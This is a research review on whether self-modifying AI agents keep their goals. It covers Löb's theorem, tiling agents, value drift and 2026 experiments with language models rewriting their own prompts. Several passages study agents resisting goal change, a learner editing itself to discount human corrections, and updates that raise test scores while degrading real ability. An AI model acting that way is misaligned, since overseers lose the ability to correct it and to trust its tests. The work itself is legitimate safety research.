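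If she might also care about being changed, she compares three outcomes: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If she keeps her desires, she can choose the better of the first two, so she should change them only if the third is better than both. If her liking for each outcome follows the same probability distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, and the probability that she keeps her desires is two thirds. With ten prizes instead of two, it is 10/11. Gallow, whose assumptions allow the distributions to differ, says only that the probability is more than a half.

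Sia has the same reason to keep her desires as Kreps's diner has to book a restaurant that serves both fish and steak. By keeping them, she keeps the option of choosing the prize she now prefers. Gallow thinks this reasoning applies to many other decisions, but not all. He imagines two buttons, one on the left and one on the right. Pressing either one makes Sia want only to press the other as often as possible. At present she wants only to press the left button as often as possible. She can't press it even once without changing her goal, so she best achieves her current goal by changing it.

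Gallow can't say how often Sia would keep her desires in general, because he has a probability distribution over desires but none over the decisions she might face. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a broader objection to a related argument by Turner and colleagues. Even if most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour some action, we can infer little from that about what an agent with one particular set of values will do.

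The assumption that outcomes are independent is also unrealistic. An agent that wants prize a if it keeps its desires will normally still want a if it changes them. The more strongly these two desires are correlated, the closer we get to the case in which Sia cares only about the prize and never has a reason to change. But a designer could train an agent to welcome being changed, which would have the opposite effect. So two thirds is not a forecast for any agent someone might build. Gallow's result does show that an agent's reason to keep its goals doesn't depend on what kind of goals it has.

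### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument can use only means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply to agents with any goal, however pointless.

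In one example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will no longer have this goal on the second. She paints all through the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. They argue that she was never irrational, because on the first day she was working towards her goal and on the second she no longer had it.

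On one common view of means-rationality, someone who wants to run a marathon but isn't training for it can fix the inconsistency either by starting to train or by giving up the marathon. If both count as rational, means-rationality alone does not forbid dropping a goal.

But Marian decides not to press the button on the first day, when she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses. If she had thrown away her only tin of blue paint that day, we would call this irrational without waiting for the second day.

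Southan and colleagues reply that throwing away the paint would leave her on the second day with a goal she couldn't achieve, while dropping the goal would leave nobody with an unachieved goal. In their view, means-rationality normally forbids an agent to deprive its later self of the means it will need, but not when the means is the goal itself.

This reply seems to be wrong about when the irrationality occurs. A patient who wants to recover but refuses the only effective medicine is irrational when she refuses, even if she later recovers by luck, because she rejects the means to a goal she has at the time. Marian makes the same mistake on the first day.

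The reply works better for a different kind of goal. Someone may want to go to a concert tomorrow only if she still feels like it. She has no reason to make sure she will, and if she loses the wish and stays at home, she loses nothing she wanted. If Marian wanted a blue wall only while she still wanted it, she could leave the button alone. The argument for preserving goals therefore applies to goals about how the world should be whether or not the agent still cares.

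Andreou (2023) discusses Tenenbaum's view that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any time within it. An example is the self-torturer, who never stops turning up the current. On this view, Marian might have acted irrationally over the two days even if she made no mistake at any single moment.

The timing argument survives only as a claim about what rationality requires. Having a goal doesn't commit an agent to keeping it forever, and an agent that has lost a goal is not irrational for ignoring it. Southan and colleagues do not predict that agents will drop their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

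To predict what an agent will do, we need to know how it makes choices. Suppose Marian is replaced by a program that assigns 1 to a blue wall on the second day and 0 to anything else. If the program is realistic, it presses the button, because the wall is worth 1 if it presses and 0 if it doesn't. If it is ignorant, it rates the two options equally. If it is hedonistic, it may replace the goal with one that any wall would satisfy. These predictions don't depend on whether we call dropping the goal irrational. Even if we proved that rationality requires agents to keep their goals, a particular agent might not do so, since agents are not always rational.

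### Preferences that an agent would replace

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent starts with a single utility function and discounts exponentially. An agent without these features may want to change its preferences even if it predicts the results perfectly and judges them by its current standards.

The present-biased agent, for example, foresees on day 0 that it will take the 60 instead of waiting for the 100. If it could edit its later preferences, it would remove the bias from day 1 onwards but keep today's, because by its present standards today does matter more. Its successor would discount exponentially and have no further reason to change. Like son-of-CDT, the successor inherits a special date from its creator, because all its plans start from the day of the edit.

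Other preferences cause trouble because they conflict. Suppose a robot values both chess and checkers but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. In the morning it gives up two games of chess for one of checkers, and in the afternoon it gives up two games of checkers for one of chess. This leaves it with one fewer game of each. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) predicts that self-improving systems will want to clarify their goals, and uses a player of both games to show that they need a way to weigh one goal against another. Any fixed rate would prevent the robot's loss, so it has a reason to adopt one, but its conflicting preferences don't determine which.

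A third kind of preference looks reasonable in a single decision but does badly over many. Suppose a gambler counts a loss two and a half times as heavily as an equal gain. Someone offers her a coin toss in which she wins $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails.

Value of one toss = 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25

She refuses, and if she gets the same offer a hundred times and judges each toss separately, she refuses every time. Yet a hundred tosses would earn her $5,000 on average, with less than one chance in 2,000 of losing money overall. If she cares about her total winnings, she would do better to stop reacting to each toss. But she has nothing to correct if she minds the pain of each loss, because she would lose about fifty of the hundred tosses.

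An agent's preferences can also have gaps. Suppose a traveller has no preference between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains, even if $100 were added to either one. She keeps what she has unless she clearly prefers the alternative. A coin toss will decide which of two offers she gets.

| Coin | She starts with | She can swap it for |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | The sea | The mountains |
| Tails | The mountains | The sea and $100 |

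If she refuses both swaps, she has an even chance of the sea or the mountains. If she accepts whichever swap she is offered, she has an even chance of the sea with $100 or the mountains. The second prospect is better by her own preferences, so before the toss she has a reason to fill the gap in them by ranking the sea with $100 above the mountains, and the mountains above the sea.

She could get this benefit without changing her preferences by planning to accept either swap and then keeping to the plan, as a resolute agent would. But if she can't rely on herself to do that, filling the gap is safer. The same is true of the agent that has no preference between running for one hour and running for two. Its designer relies on that gap to be able to switch it off, so the designer would have to make sure the agent can follow a plan across several offers without rewriting its preferences.

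## Can an agent prove that its successor is trustworthy?

The realistic agents in the last section kept their goals because they could predict what a changed self would do. But an agent often changes itself to become more capable, and then it can't predict its successor's actions in detail. A chess player can't predict every move of a stronger opponent, because if she could, she would play as well as he does. She can still predict that he will probably beat her, because she knows he wants to win and looks further ahead.

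Researchers call this kind of general reasoning about a more capable successor Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked that it is hard to write characters cleverer than their author. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as a problem of delegation, in which the first agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, but the successor will be more intelligent. The problem is much the same whether the agent edits its own code or builds a new machine, because its future self is also part of the world it has to reason about.

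### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program described earlier, starts with one part that deals with the world and another that searches for proofs (Schmidhuber, *Gödel Machines*, 2003). The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now will bring higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine switches, and the new program may replace even the searcher.

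The value of leaving the code alone includes the value of any rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose a machine earns 10 points an hour and has 100 hours left. One rewrite takes an hour to install, raises its earnings to 12 points an hour and ends the search. A second rewrite also takes an hour to install but raises its earnings to 20, and the machine can prove it would find this one after 10 hours of searching.

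Never rewriting = 100 × 10 = 1,000

Rewriting now = 99 × 12 = 1,188

Waiting for the better rewrite = 10 × 10 + 89 × 20 = 1,880

The machine waits because the first rewrite has to beat 1,880, not just 1,000. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

This guarantee rests on the machine's axioms, which describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and what it knows about its environment. One axiom might specify how a counter in the processor changes from one cycle to the next. If radiation flips a bit in that counter, the axiom is false and the proof no longer guarantees anything. Schmidhuber also accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time.

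A new proof searcher would be an especially useful improvement, but it is also particularly hard to prove good, because the machine would have to show that the new searcher's later rewrites will also be good, without knowing what they will be.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents act only on proofs. A Mars rover built this way would drive a route only after proving it safe. The rover might try to replace itself with a new version that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster, and so would drive routes the old version never considered.

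The rover's proofs use a theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A computer can check such a list line by line. We can encode the list as a number, so "T proves S" is a statement about numbers, namely that some number encodes a proof of S. We can therefore use T to reason about what T proves. Logicians write □S for "T proves S".

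Let S be the statement that a particular route is safe. To approve the new version, the rover reasons as follows:

1. It reads the new code and proves that if the new version drives the route, then □S.
2. It wants to conclude that if the new version drives the route, then S.
3. To get from one to the other, it needs □S → S, or "if T proves that this route is safe, then it is safe".

Although the rover already relies on T's proofs, T cannot always prove the missing step, □S → S. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove □S → S only if it already proves S. The rover can therefore fill the gap only for routes it could have proved safe without mentioning the new version. If T proved □S → S for every route, it would prove every route safe, including one over a cliff. Since T also proves that the cliff is dangerous, it would contradict itself.

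### Why Löb's theorem holds

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P, because checking a proof is a calculation that T can carry out.
- T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q, because anyone with both proofs can join them.
- T proves that if □P, then □□P, because T can establish the first fact about itself.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S", written □L → S. Gödel showed how to build such sentences in arithmetic.

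Now assume that T proves □S → S. Within T, we can argue:

1. Suppose □L. Since L is equivalent to □L → S, T also proves □L → S.
2. By the third fact, T proves □L.
3. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of S, so □S.
4. By the assumption, S.

By this argument, T proves □L → S, which is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first fact, T then proves □L, and from □L and □L → S it proves S.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If S is "0 = 1", then □S → S means that T never proves 0 = 1. If T could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

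### A chain of weaker theories

The rover can avoid the obstacle for a while by using a stronger theory than its successor. Start with a theory T₀. Let T₁ contain everything in T₀ plus, for every statement S, the axiom "if T₀ proves S, then S". Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the added axioms are about proofs in T₀, not proofs in T₁. We can build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on.

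| Version of the rover | Theory it uses | Strongest theory in the series it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₃ | T₂ |
| 2 | T₂ | T₁ |
| 3 | T₁ | T₀ |
| 4 | T₀ | None |

Each version may be faster than the one before, but it accepts fewer proofs. The fourth version can't approve a successor that reasons as well as it does. A rover that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can make a thousand changes, enough for 19 years at one a week but only 17 minutes at one a second.

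### Restricting what the agent must trust

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle. If the rover accepts only proofs of at most k symbols, there are finitely many, so T could verify them one by one, but that verification would be far longer than k symbols. A short general argument is blocked by a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) takes from earlier work by Andrew Critch. Roughly, if T can prove for every large k that S is true whenever it has a proof of at most k symbols, then S already has such a proof once k is large enough.

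The same theorem can help programs cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays against its own copy, such a proof would make them both cooperate. By the bounded theorem, the proof exists for large enough k, so both copies find it and cooperate. The rover can't benefit like this, because proving that a route is safe doesn't affect whether it is.

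A method called parametric polymorphism lets every version of the rover use the same theory. The theory includes an unspecified whole number κ and a weakened rule of trust: if κ is above zero and the theory proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1. Before acting, each version has to prove that the rover will be safe for the next κ steps. It knows that its successor will have to do the same, so it can conclude that the successor will be safe for κ − 1 steps. If it also proves that the present step is safe, it has proved safety for all κ steps.

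However, the theory can't prove that κ is above zero, and if κ is zero, the guarantee is empty. An outsider who accepts the theory for every value of κ can conclude that the rover will be safe for any number of steps, but the rover can't draw that conclusion within the theory.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, discusses two constructions from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. In both, each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, and the agents' theories never fall below a chosen strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but thinks they have a "nonstandard flavor". He also considers a successor that may think but not act. For example, the rover's designers could let it rewrite the code that finds proofs but not the code that checks them and drives. The old checker would check each new proof, so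 the rover would not have to trust any proof in advance. But the rover could then never improve the checker or its axioms.

Another approach changes the logic. Many standard models of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences and reason about its own knowledge as T reasons about its proofs, Löb's theorem lets it derive every statement, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several common logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent this way, and proposes two that do not. Any such logic must give up something the proof of Löb's theorem uses. If it gives up the third fact, for instance, an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it.

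### Trusting to a degree

An agent that acts on probabilities only needs to believe that its successor will usually be right. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described a system that can have almost perfect knowledge of its own probabilities. If the system gives a statement a probability strictly between 0.6 and 0.7, the system is certain that this probability is strictly between 0.6 and 0.7. The same is true for any other range.

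The word "strictly" prevents a paradox. Let G be the sentence "the system gives G a probability below 0.5". If the system gave G a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that this was below 0.5, and therefore certain of G. If it gave G a probability of 0.6, it would be certain that G was false. That leaves exactly 0.5, where the system can't tell whether the probability it gives G is 0.5 or slightly below.

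No real computer could run this system. Reflective oracles, a related device, let a program look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* points out that this doesn't solve the problem of Vingean reflection, because trusting someone is easy when you can predict everything they will do.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, comes closer. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm, called a logical inductor, revises these probabilities as it computes more. We can think of them as prices at which it will buy and sell bets. It sets them so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

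One consequence is a form of self-trust. Suppose a logical inductor considers a statement S and a later date on which it will have thought for longer. If we call its later self confident when it gives S a probability above p, then approximately:

Probability now that S is true and the later self is confident ≥ p × probability now that the later self is confident

For example, let S be the statement that a route is safe and let p be 0.9. If the inductor thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its later self will be that confident in S, it now assigns a probability of at least about 0.36 to the route being safe and its later self being that confident. It doesn't need to know what its later self will discover or how, which fits Vingean reflection well.

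But the property holds only in the limit, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a good approximation by any particular time. Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The inductor also trusts only the beliefs of later versions of the same algorithm, not their actions. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a research mentoring programme, Demski wants to study when one inductor should trust another.

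### Tiling theorems for agents that maximise utility

A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent does not want to change it in later versions of itself, so it repeats from version to version like tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* proves tiling theorems for two versions of updateless decision theory. Both theorems assume a version of the fairness condition described earlier, namely that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behavior.

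UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy at once. It never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have included the modified behaviour in its policy from the start. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no later self makes a real decision, so there is no one to trust, and because a realistic agent can't work out its response to every situation in advance.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which can cause a coordination problem. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other self will press red with probability q, the options are worth:

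Red = 5 × q

Green = 10 × (1 − q)

It presses red whenever q is above two thirds. An agent with that belief would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume that the agent faces no coordination problems of this kind.

The most interesting theorem lets the agent know its later self's decision rule without knowing what that rule will recommend. Suppose our rover will reach a fork tomorrow. By its present beliefs, going left is worth 6 and going right is worth 8. It can lock its steering today or leave the choice to its later self. The theorem requires the rover to value its later choice as highly as the best option, in this case at 8, so locking the steering gains nothing. Suppose the rover instead thinks there is a one in ten chance that its later self will miscalculate and go left:

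Value of leaving the choice open = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8

It would then prefer to lock the steering to the right. Demski and colleagues admit their assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also limit each modification to forcing one later action.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, no modification looks more than ε better than leaving itself alone. In the example, ε is 0.2. For a certain kind of learning agent, the average gap then shrinks towards zero. The average can shrink even if serious mistakes continue, as long as they become rare enough, so this is less reassuring when a single mistake could be fatal. The result also needs assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are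 related. The agent can avoid needing some of these by committing itself to explore, but Everitt and colleagues warned that an agent might remove habits such as exploring.

This work is still at an early stage. In January 2026, Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* described a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement on the first. The first paper treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work as intended. In the second, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. At the end of February, according to his essay *Coherent Care*, Demski was still deciding on a next step for the following theorem.

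### Evidence instead of proof

A sceptic could say that all this solves a problem practical agents don't have. Patients trust surgeons because of their training and record, without proof that an operation will succeed. Existing self-improving programs test their changes. A rover that has driven a thousand routes safely on T's proofs has good evidence that T is reliable, even though T can't prove it.

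One reply is that the number of changes matters. A person can reasonably ignore a one in a million chance that a single change will ruin her, but a program that makes a billion such changes should expect about a thousand disasters. Demski and colleagues also suspect that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

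Tests can also measure the wrong thing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code and found a mismatch between an agent's score on a programming benchmark and its potential for further self-improvement. Choosing successors by score may therefore exclude the ones that would have led to the best later versions.

An automatic check, or gate, is a program that always reaches a decision about whether to accept a proposed update. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Suppose the current program outputs 0 and an improvement is any program that outputs 1. Someone can write an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the update,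 it has accepted a program that isn't an improvement, and if it rejects the update, it has rejected one that is. The result also holds for gates that make random choices, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

This result counts against relying on tests, but requiring proof doesn't avoid the problem. A gate that demands a proof will reject the update, which will then output 1. If its axioms are true, such a gate never accepts a bad update, but it must reject some good ones. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can avoid both errors if it judges a known, finite list of updates by how they perform within a fixed running time, because it can run them all. But it has no guarantee about what an update does after that time.

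Proof can't replace evidence altogether. A proof that a rover won't tip over needs an axiom about how its wheels grip sand, and somebody has to learn that by driving on sand. Proof is more useful for questions that the code alone can settle, such as whether a faster program gives the same answers as the old one. In a reply to comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he had lost interest in proving every action safe. He would rather prove that a system as a whole keeps certain properties, and then examine what happens when the proof's assumptions are not exactly true.

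## How can goals drift when every change looks acceptable?

Proofs and tests usually compare an agent's next version with its present one. An agent can approve every change on that basis and still end up with goals it would have rejected at the start, because earlier changes may have altered the standard it uses to judge later ones.

### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander gives the best-known example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. He would still be very unlikely to kill anybody, and he could give the money to a charity that saves lives, so he takes the pill. Then he gets the same offer again.

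Suppose Gandhi would accept a total drop of five percentage points but no more. He takes five pills, intending to stop. But he is now 95 per cent Gandhi and cares a little less about pacifism, so he accepts another five-point drop. At 90 per cent he does the same, and the pattern repeats until he has taken a hundred pills and has $100 million and no reluctance to murder. Each version of Gandhi approved of the pills he took, but the original would have refused to take all hundred.

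Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to fix a stopping point before taking the first pill. He could swear to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The original Gandhi has to choose the stopping point, because 95 per cent Gandhi would prefer to stop at 90. Alexander compares this to someone who plays a computer game past midnight, ten minutes at a time. Present bias affects the player as the pills affect Gandhi, and a rule of stopping at midnight works like the oath.

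Perfect foresight would also protect Gandhi. Suppose each man knows exactly what the later ones will do. Anyone at 5 per cent or below will go all the way to 0. The man at 6 per cent can see that one more pill would lead to 0, a drop of six points, so he refuses it. Anyone between 7 and 11 will therefore stop at 6. The man at 12 would also fall six points if he took a pill, so he refuses, and the same reasoning applies at every higher multiple of six. The original Gandhi can safely take four pills, because he knows he will refuse the next one at 96. An oath would gain him only one more pill.

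This protection is fragile, though. If the man at 96 wrongly believes he will stop at 95, he takes another pill and continues down to 90, the next stopping point. Each such mistake lowers him by another six points, which he never regains.

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the example to a program that becomes faster if it worries less about hurting people. The program is sure that 95 per cent of its present reluctance is safe, so it lowers its reluctance to that level. Its successor applies the same rule and lowers it to 90.25 per cent of the original. After fourteen versions, less than half of the original reluctance is left. To prevent this, the program would have to predict how a lower reluctance will affect a more capable successor's willingness to lower it again. A ban on changing the same value twice in a row wouldn't be enough, because the successor that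 lowers it further may come ten versions later.

One reader replied that almost any artificial agent would want to avoid value drift, so its designers don't need to solve the problem for it. But an agent that wants to avoid drift can still fail to if it misjudges what its successors will do. Another reader pointed out that some drift may be an improvement, such as when an agent adjusts one value to make it consistent with the rest.

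### Small errors of choice

Everitt and colleagues' theorem that realistic agents never hand over to a worse successor holds only if the agents always choose the best available action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens if the agent chooses slightly less well.

They kept the earlier model, in which the agent selects its next policy along with each action and, with a discount factor of γ, no future is worth more than 1 / (1 − γ). But the first version now makes small errors: taking into account everything its successors will do, its choice is worth at most ε less than the best one. Tětek and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse the policy in charge at step t can be than the original policy:

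Average loss from step t onwards ≤ min(ε / γ^(t − 1), 1 / (1 − γ))

This loss is measured at step t, without discounting it back to the start. To prove the bound, suppose the policy in charge at step t loses δ. Discounted to the first step, that loss is γ^(t − 1) × δ. The first version's choice is within ε of the best, so γ^(t − 1) × δ can be at most ε. Dividing by γ^(t − 1) gives the first part of the formula. The second part caps the loss at the most an agent can lose.

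Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the permitted error ε is 0.01, and a program earns 1 point for each step in which it does its job. Its successors do the job through step 66 and then stop permanently. The lost future reward is worth 10 points at step 67, but only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, when discounted to the first step. The first version has therefore stayed within its permitted error.

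With γ at 0.99, the future is worth up to 100 points, and the bound reaches 100 at step 918. Making the agent more patient therefore postpones the worst case but doesn't remove it.

The first version has lost almost nothing by its own standard, but its designer may disagree. Tětek and colleagues point out that she may have included discounting only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. If she cares about step 67 as much as step 1, she has lost nearly everything she wanted.

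If an agent can't modify itself and errs by at most ε in every situation, it never loses more than ε from any step onwards. Self-modification removes this guarantee because the first version can be that accurate while its successors are less accurate.

The limit also applies only on average. A successor might work normally unless it observes a one-in-a-thousand event, in which case it stops for good. With γ at 0.9, this lowers the expected value of the first choice by less than 0.01, but if the event happens at the first step, the successor is useless from the second step on. Tětek and colleagues use a similar example to show why their theorem has to refer to averages.

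### Errors that stay the same size

The result is different for an agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs. It judges every successor by the same mistaken standard, so it never adopts one that is worse by that standard. Its original mistake remains, but self-modification does not add to it.

If the utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the agent loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ). If its probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by at most ε, it loses at most 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)). The table gives both bounds for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. At that value of γ, an agent can lose at most 10, however large its errors are.

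| Source of error | At step 1 | At step 50 | From step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.01 | 1.75 | 10 |
| Utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The rows are not directly comparable, since an error of 0.01 in a probability differs from an error of 0.01 in the value of a choice. But only the numbers in the first row grow. Tětek and colleagues found that using the wrong discount factor also gives a constant bound.

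A constant bound can still be very high. With γ at 0.99, the bound for errors of belief is 99.5 out of a possible 100, and Tětek and colleagues show that it overstates the worst case by a factor of at most two. An agent whose probabilities are never wrong by more than one percentage point can therefore lose, from the first step, half of what it could have achieved. This can happen when a single failure ruins everything that follows, because the agent runs a slightly higher risk of failure at every step than it realises.

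All these figures are worst cases. The program could stop working at step 67, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at every step and that nobody corrects it. They limit the size of its errors but not their direction, so the errors can all push the same way. Random errors, or errors that someone outside noticed and reversed, might do much less damage. The theorem doesn't explain why errors would all push the same way, but Gandhi's pills provide one reason, which is that each pill makes the next one more acceptable.

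### Changes chosen on too little evidence

An agent may also approve a change because the change does well on a small sample. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that can change the set of rules it chooses from. Like a Gödel machine, the learner makes a change only when it can prove that the change raises its utility. But if it calculates that utility from limited data, it has proved only that the change does better on those data.

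Their example is a learner that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. After each round, it may raise the polynomial's degree by one. Each new set of polynomials includes the previous one, so the best fit to the data never gets worse and often gets better. Suppose the learner has 20 examples, and coin tosses decided their classes. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit all 20 perfectly. Although the learner had good evidence for each increase in degree, this polynomial will still be right only half the time on new examples.

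Statisticians measure the flexibility of a set of rules by its capacity. For this kind of problem, capacity is the largest number of examples that the rules can sort in every possible way. Polynomials up to degree 19 have a capacity of 20. If the capacity is limited, a learner with enough data can be confident of finding nearly the best rule in the set, wherever the data comes from. Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if all the rules it might ever reach, taken together, have limited capacity. Limiting the capacity of each set separately isn't enough, because the learner might move through infinitely many sets.

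One proposal is that a learner should accept a change only if it passes two checks. The change must improve the score on separate data by a fixed margin, and it must keep the learner's capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. A learner that tests enough changes will find a useless one that passes the first check by luck. For example, a rule that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions has about a 3 per cent chance of getting at least 60 out of 100 right. Among a hundred such rules, there is about a 94 per cent chance that at least one will.

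This theorem is about learning, so it applies to an agent's goals only if the agent learns them from data. Some designers want agents to learn what people want from examples and corrections. If such an agent becomes flexible enough, it can fit each correction as a special case and otherwise behave as before. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) develops this worry by describing a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits itself to give the corrections less weight. If each edit reduced that weight by 10 per cent, then after 22 edits a correction would have less than a tenth of its original effect. Tests of the learner's task performance might show no decline. The paper's evidence is a small simulation, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

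### Better scores from a worse program

More data would not help if the test leaves out something important. Moser and colleagues prove that a program can improve its test score with every update while getting worse at its actual job. In their proof, the test counts only the tasks the program completes within a time limit.

Suppose a program can do ten tasks, but all too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another.

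| Updates accepted | Done in time (test score) | Done slowly | Not done | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If an automatic check accepted exactly the updates that raise the test score, it would accept all five, and the program would lose half its abilities. Unlike the update that runs the check on its own code, none of these updates is designed to fool anybody, and the check measures the test score correctly.

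Unlike Gandhi's standard, which changes with every pill, the standard here stays fixed. The loss comes from the difference between what the test counts and what the designer wants. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit in most rounds and occasionally a much longer one. If the designer ran the longer test after the first update, she would see the score fall from 10 to 9. But anyone who knows the longer limit can construct another series of updates in which the slow tasks take even longer than that. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly the program could deteriorate if the updates adapt to the schedule of longer tests.

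### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Two experiments from 2026 let language models revise their own instructions or stated values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to write their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. Most runs allowed up to 20 versions.

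There were 54 runs, nine for each model. Each model had no assigned goal in three of its runs, had to make itself happier in another three, and had to make itself better, in whatever sense it chose, in the last three.

Whether a model stopped making changes depended more on the model than on its instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in every run, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o stopped in only one run. When Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's runs to 101 versions, the model was still making changes.

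Stroganov tested whether the changes were improvements, using runs in which the model was trying to make itself better. Stroganov generated new answers to the model's own test questions, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The same model, still using the old prompt, then picked the better answer in each pair without knowing which prompt had produced which. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, and Stroganov counted only preferences that were the same both times.

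| Model | Runs in which it stopped | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The sixth model, Gemini-3 Pro, stopped in two of its nine runs but was no longer available for these comparisons.

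This procedure is close to asking an earlier self whether it approves of its successor. In a blind comparison, GPT-5.1's earlier version rejected the changes GPT-5.1 had adopted more often than it preferred them. Most of the Claude models' successes came from replacing the empty prompt, and their few later changes were as likely to make the answers worse as better. The samples are small, and the judge compared the quality of answers to mostly ordinary questions, not the values behind them.

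The models also relied on very little evidence. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and explanations and found none that mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. No model repeated a test to check.

### Stable words and stable behaviour

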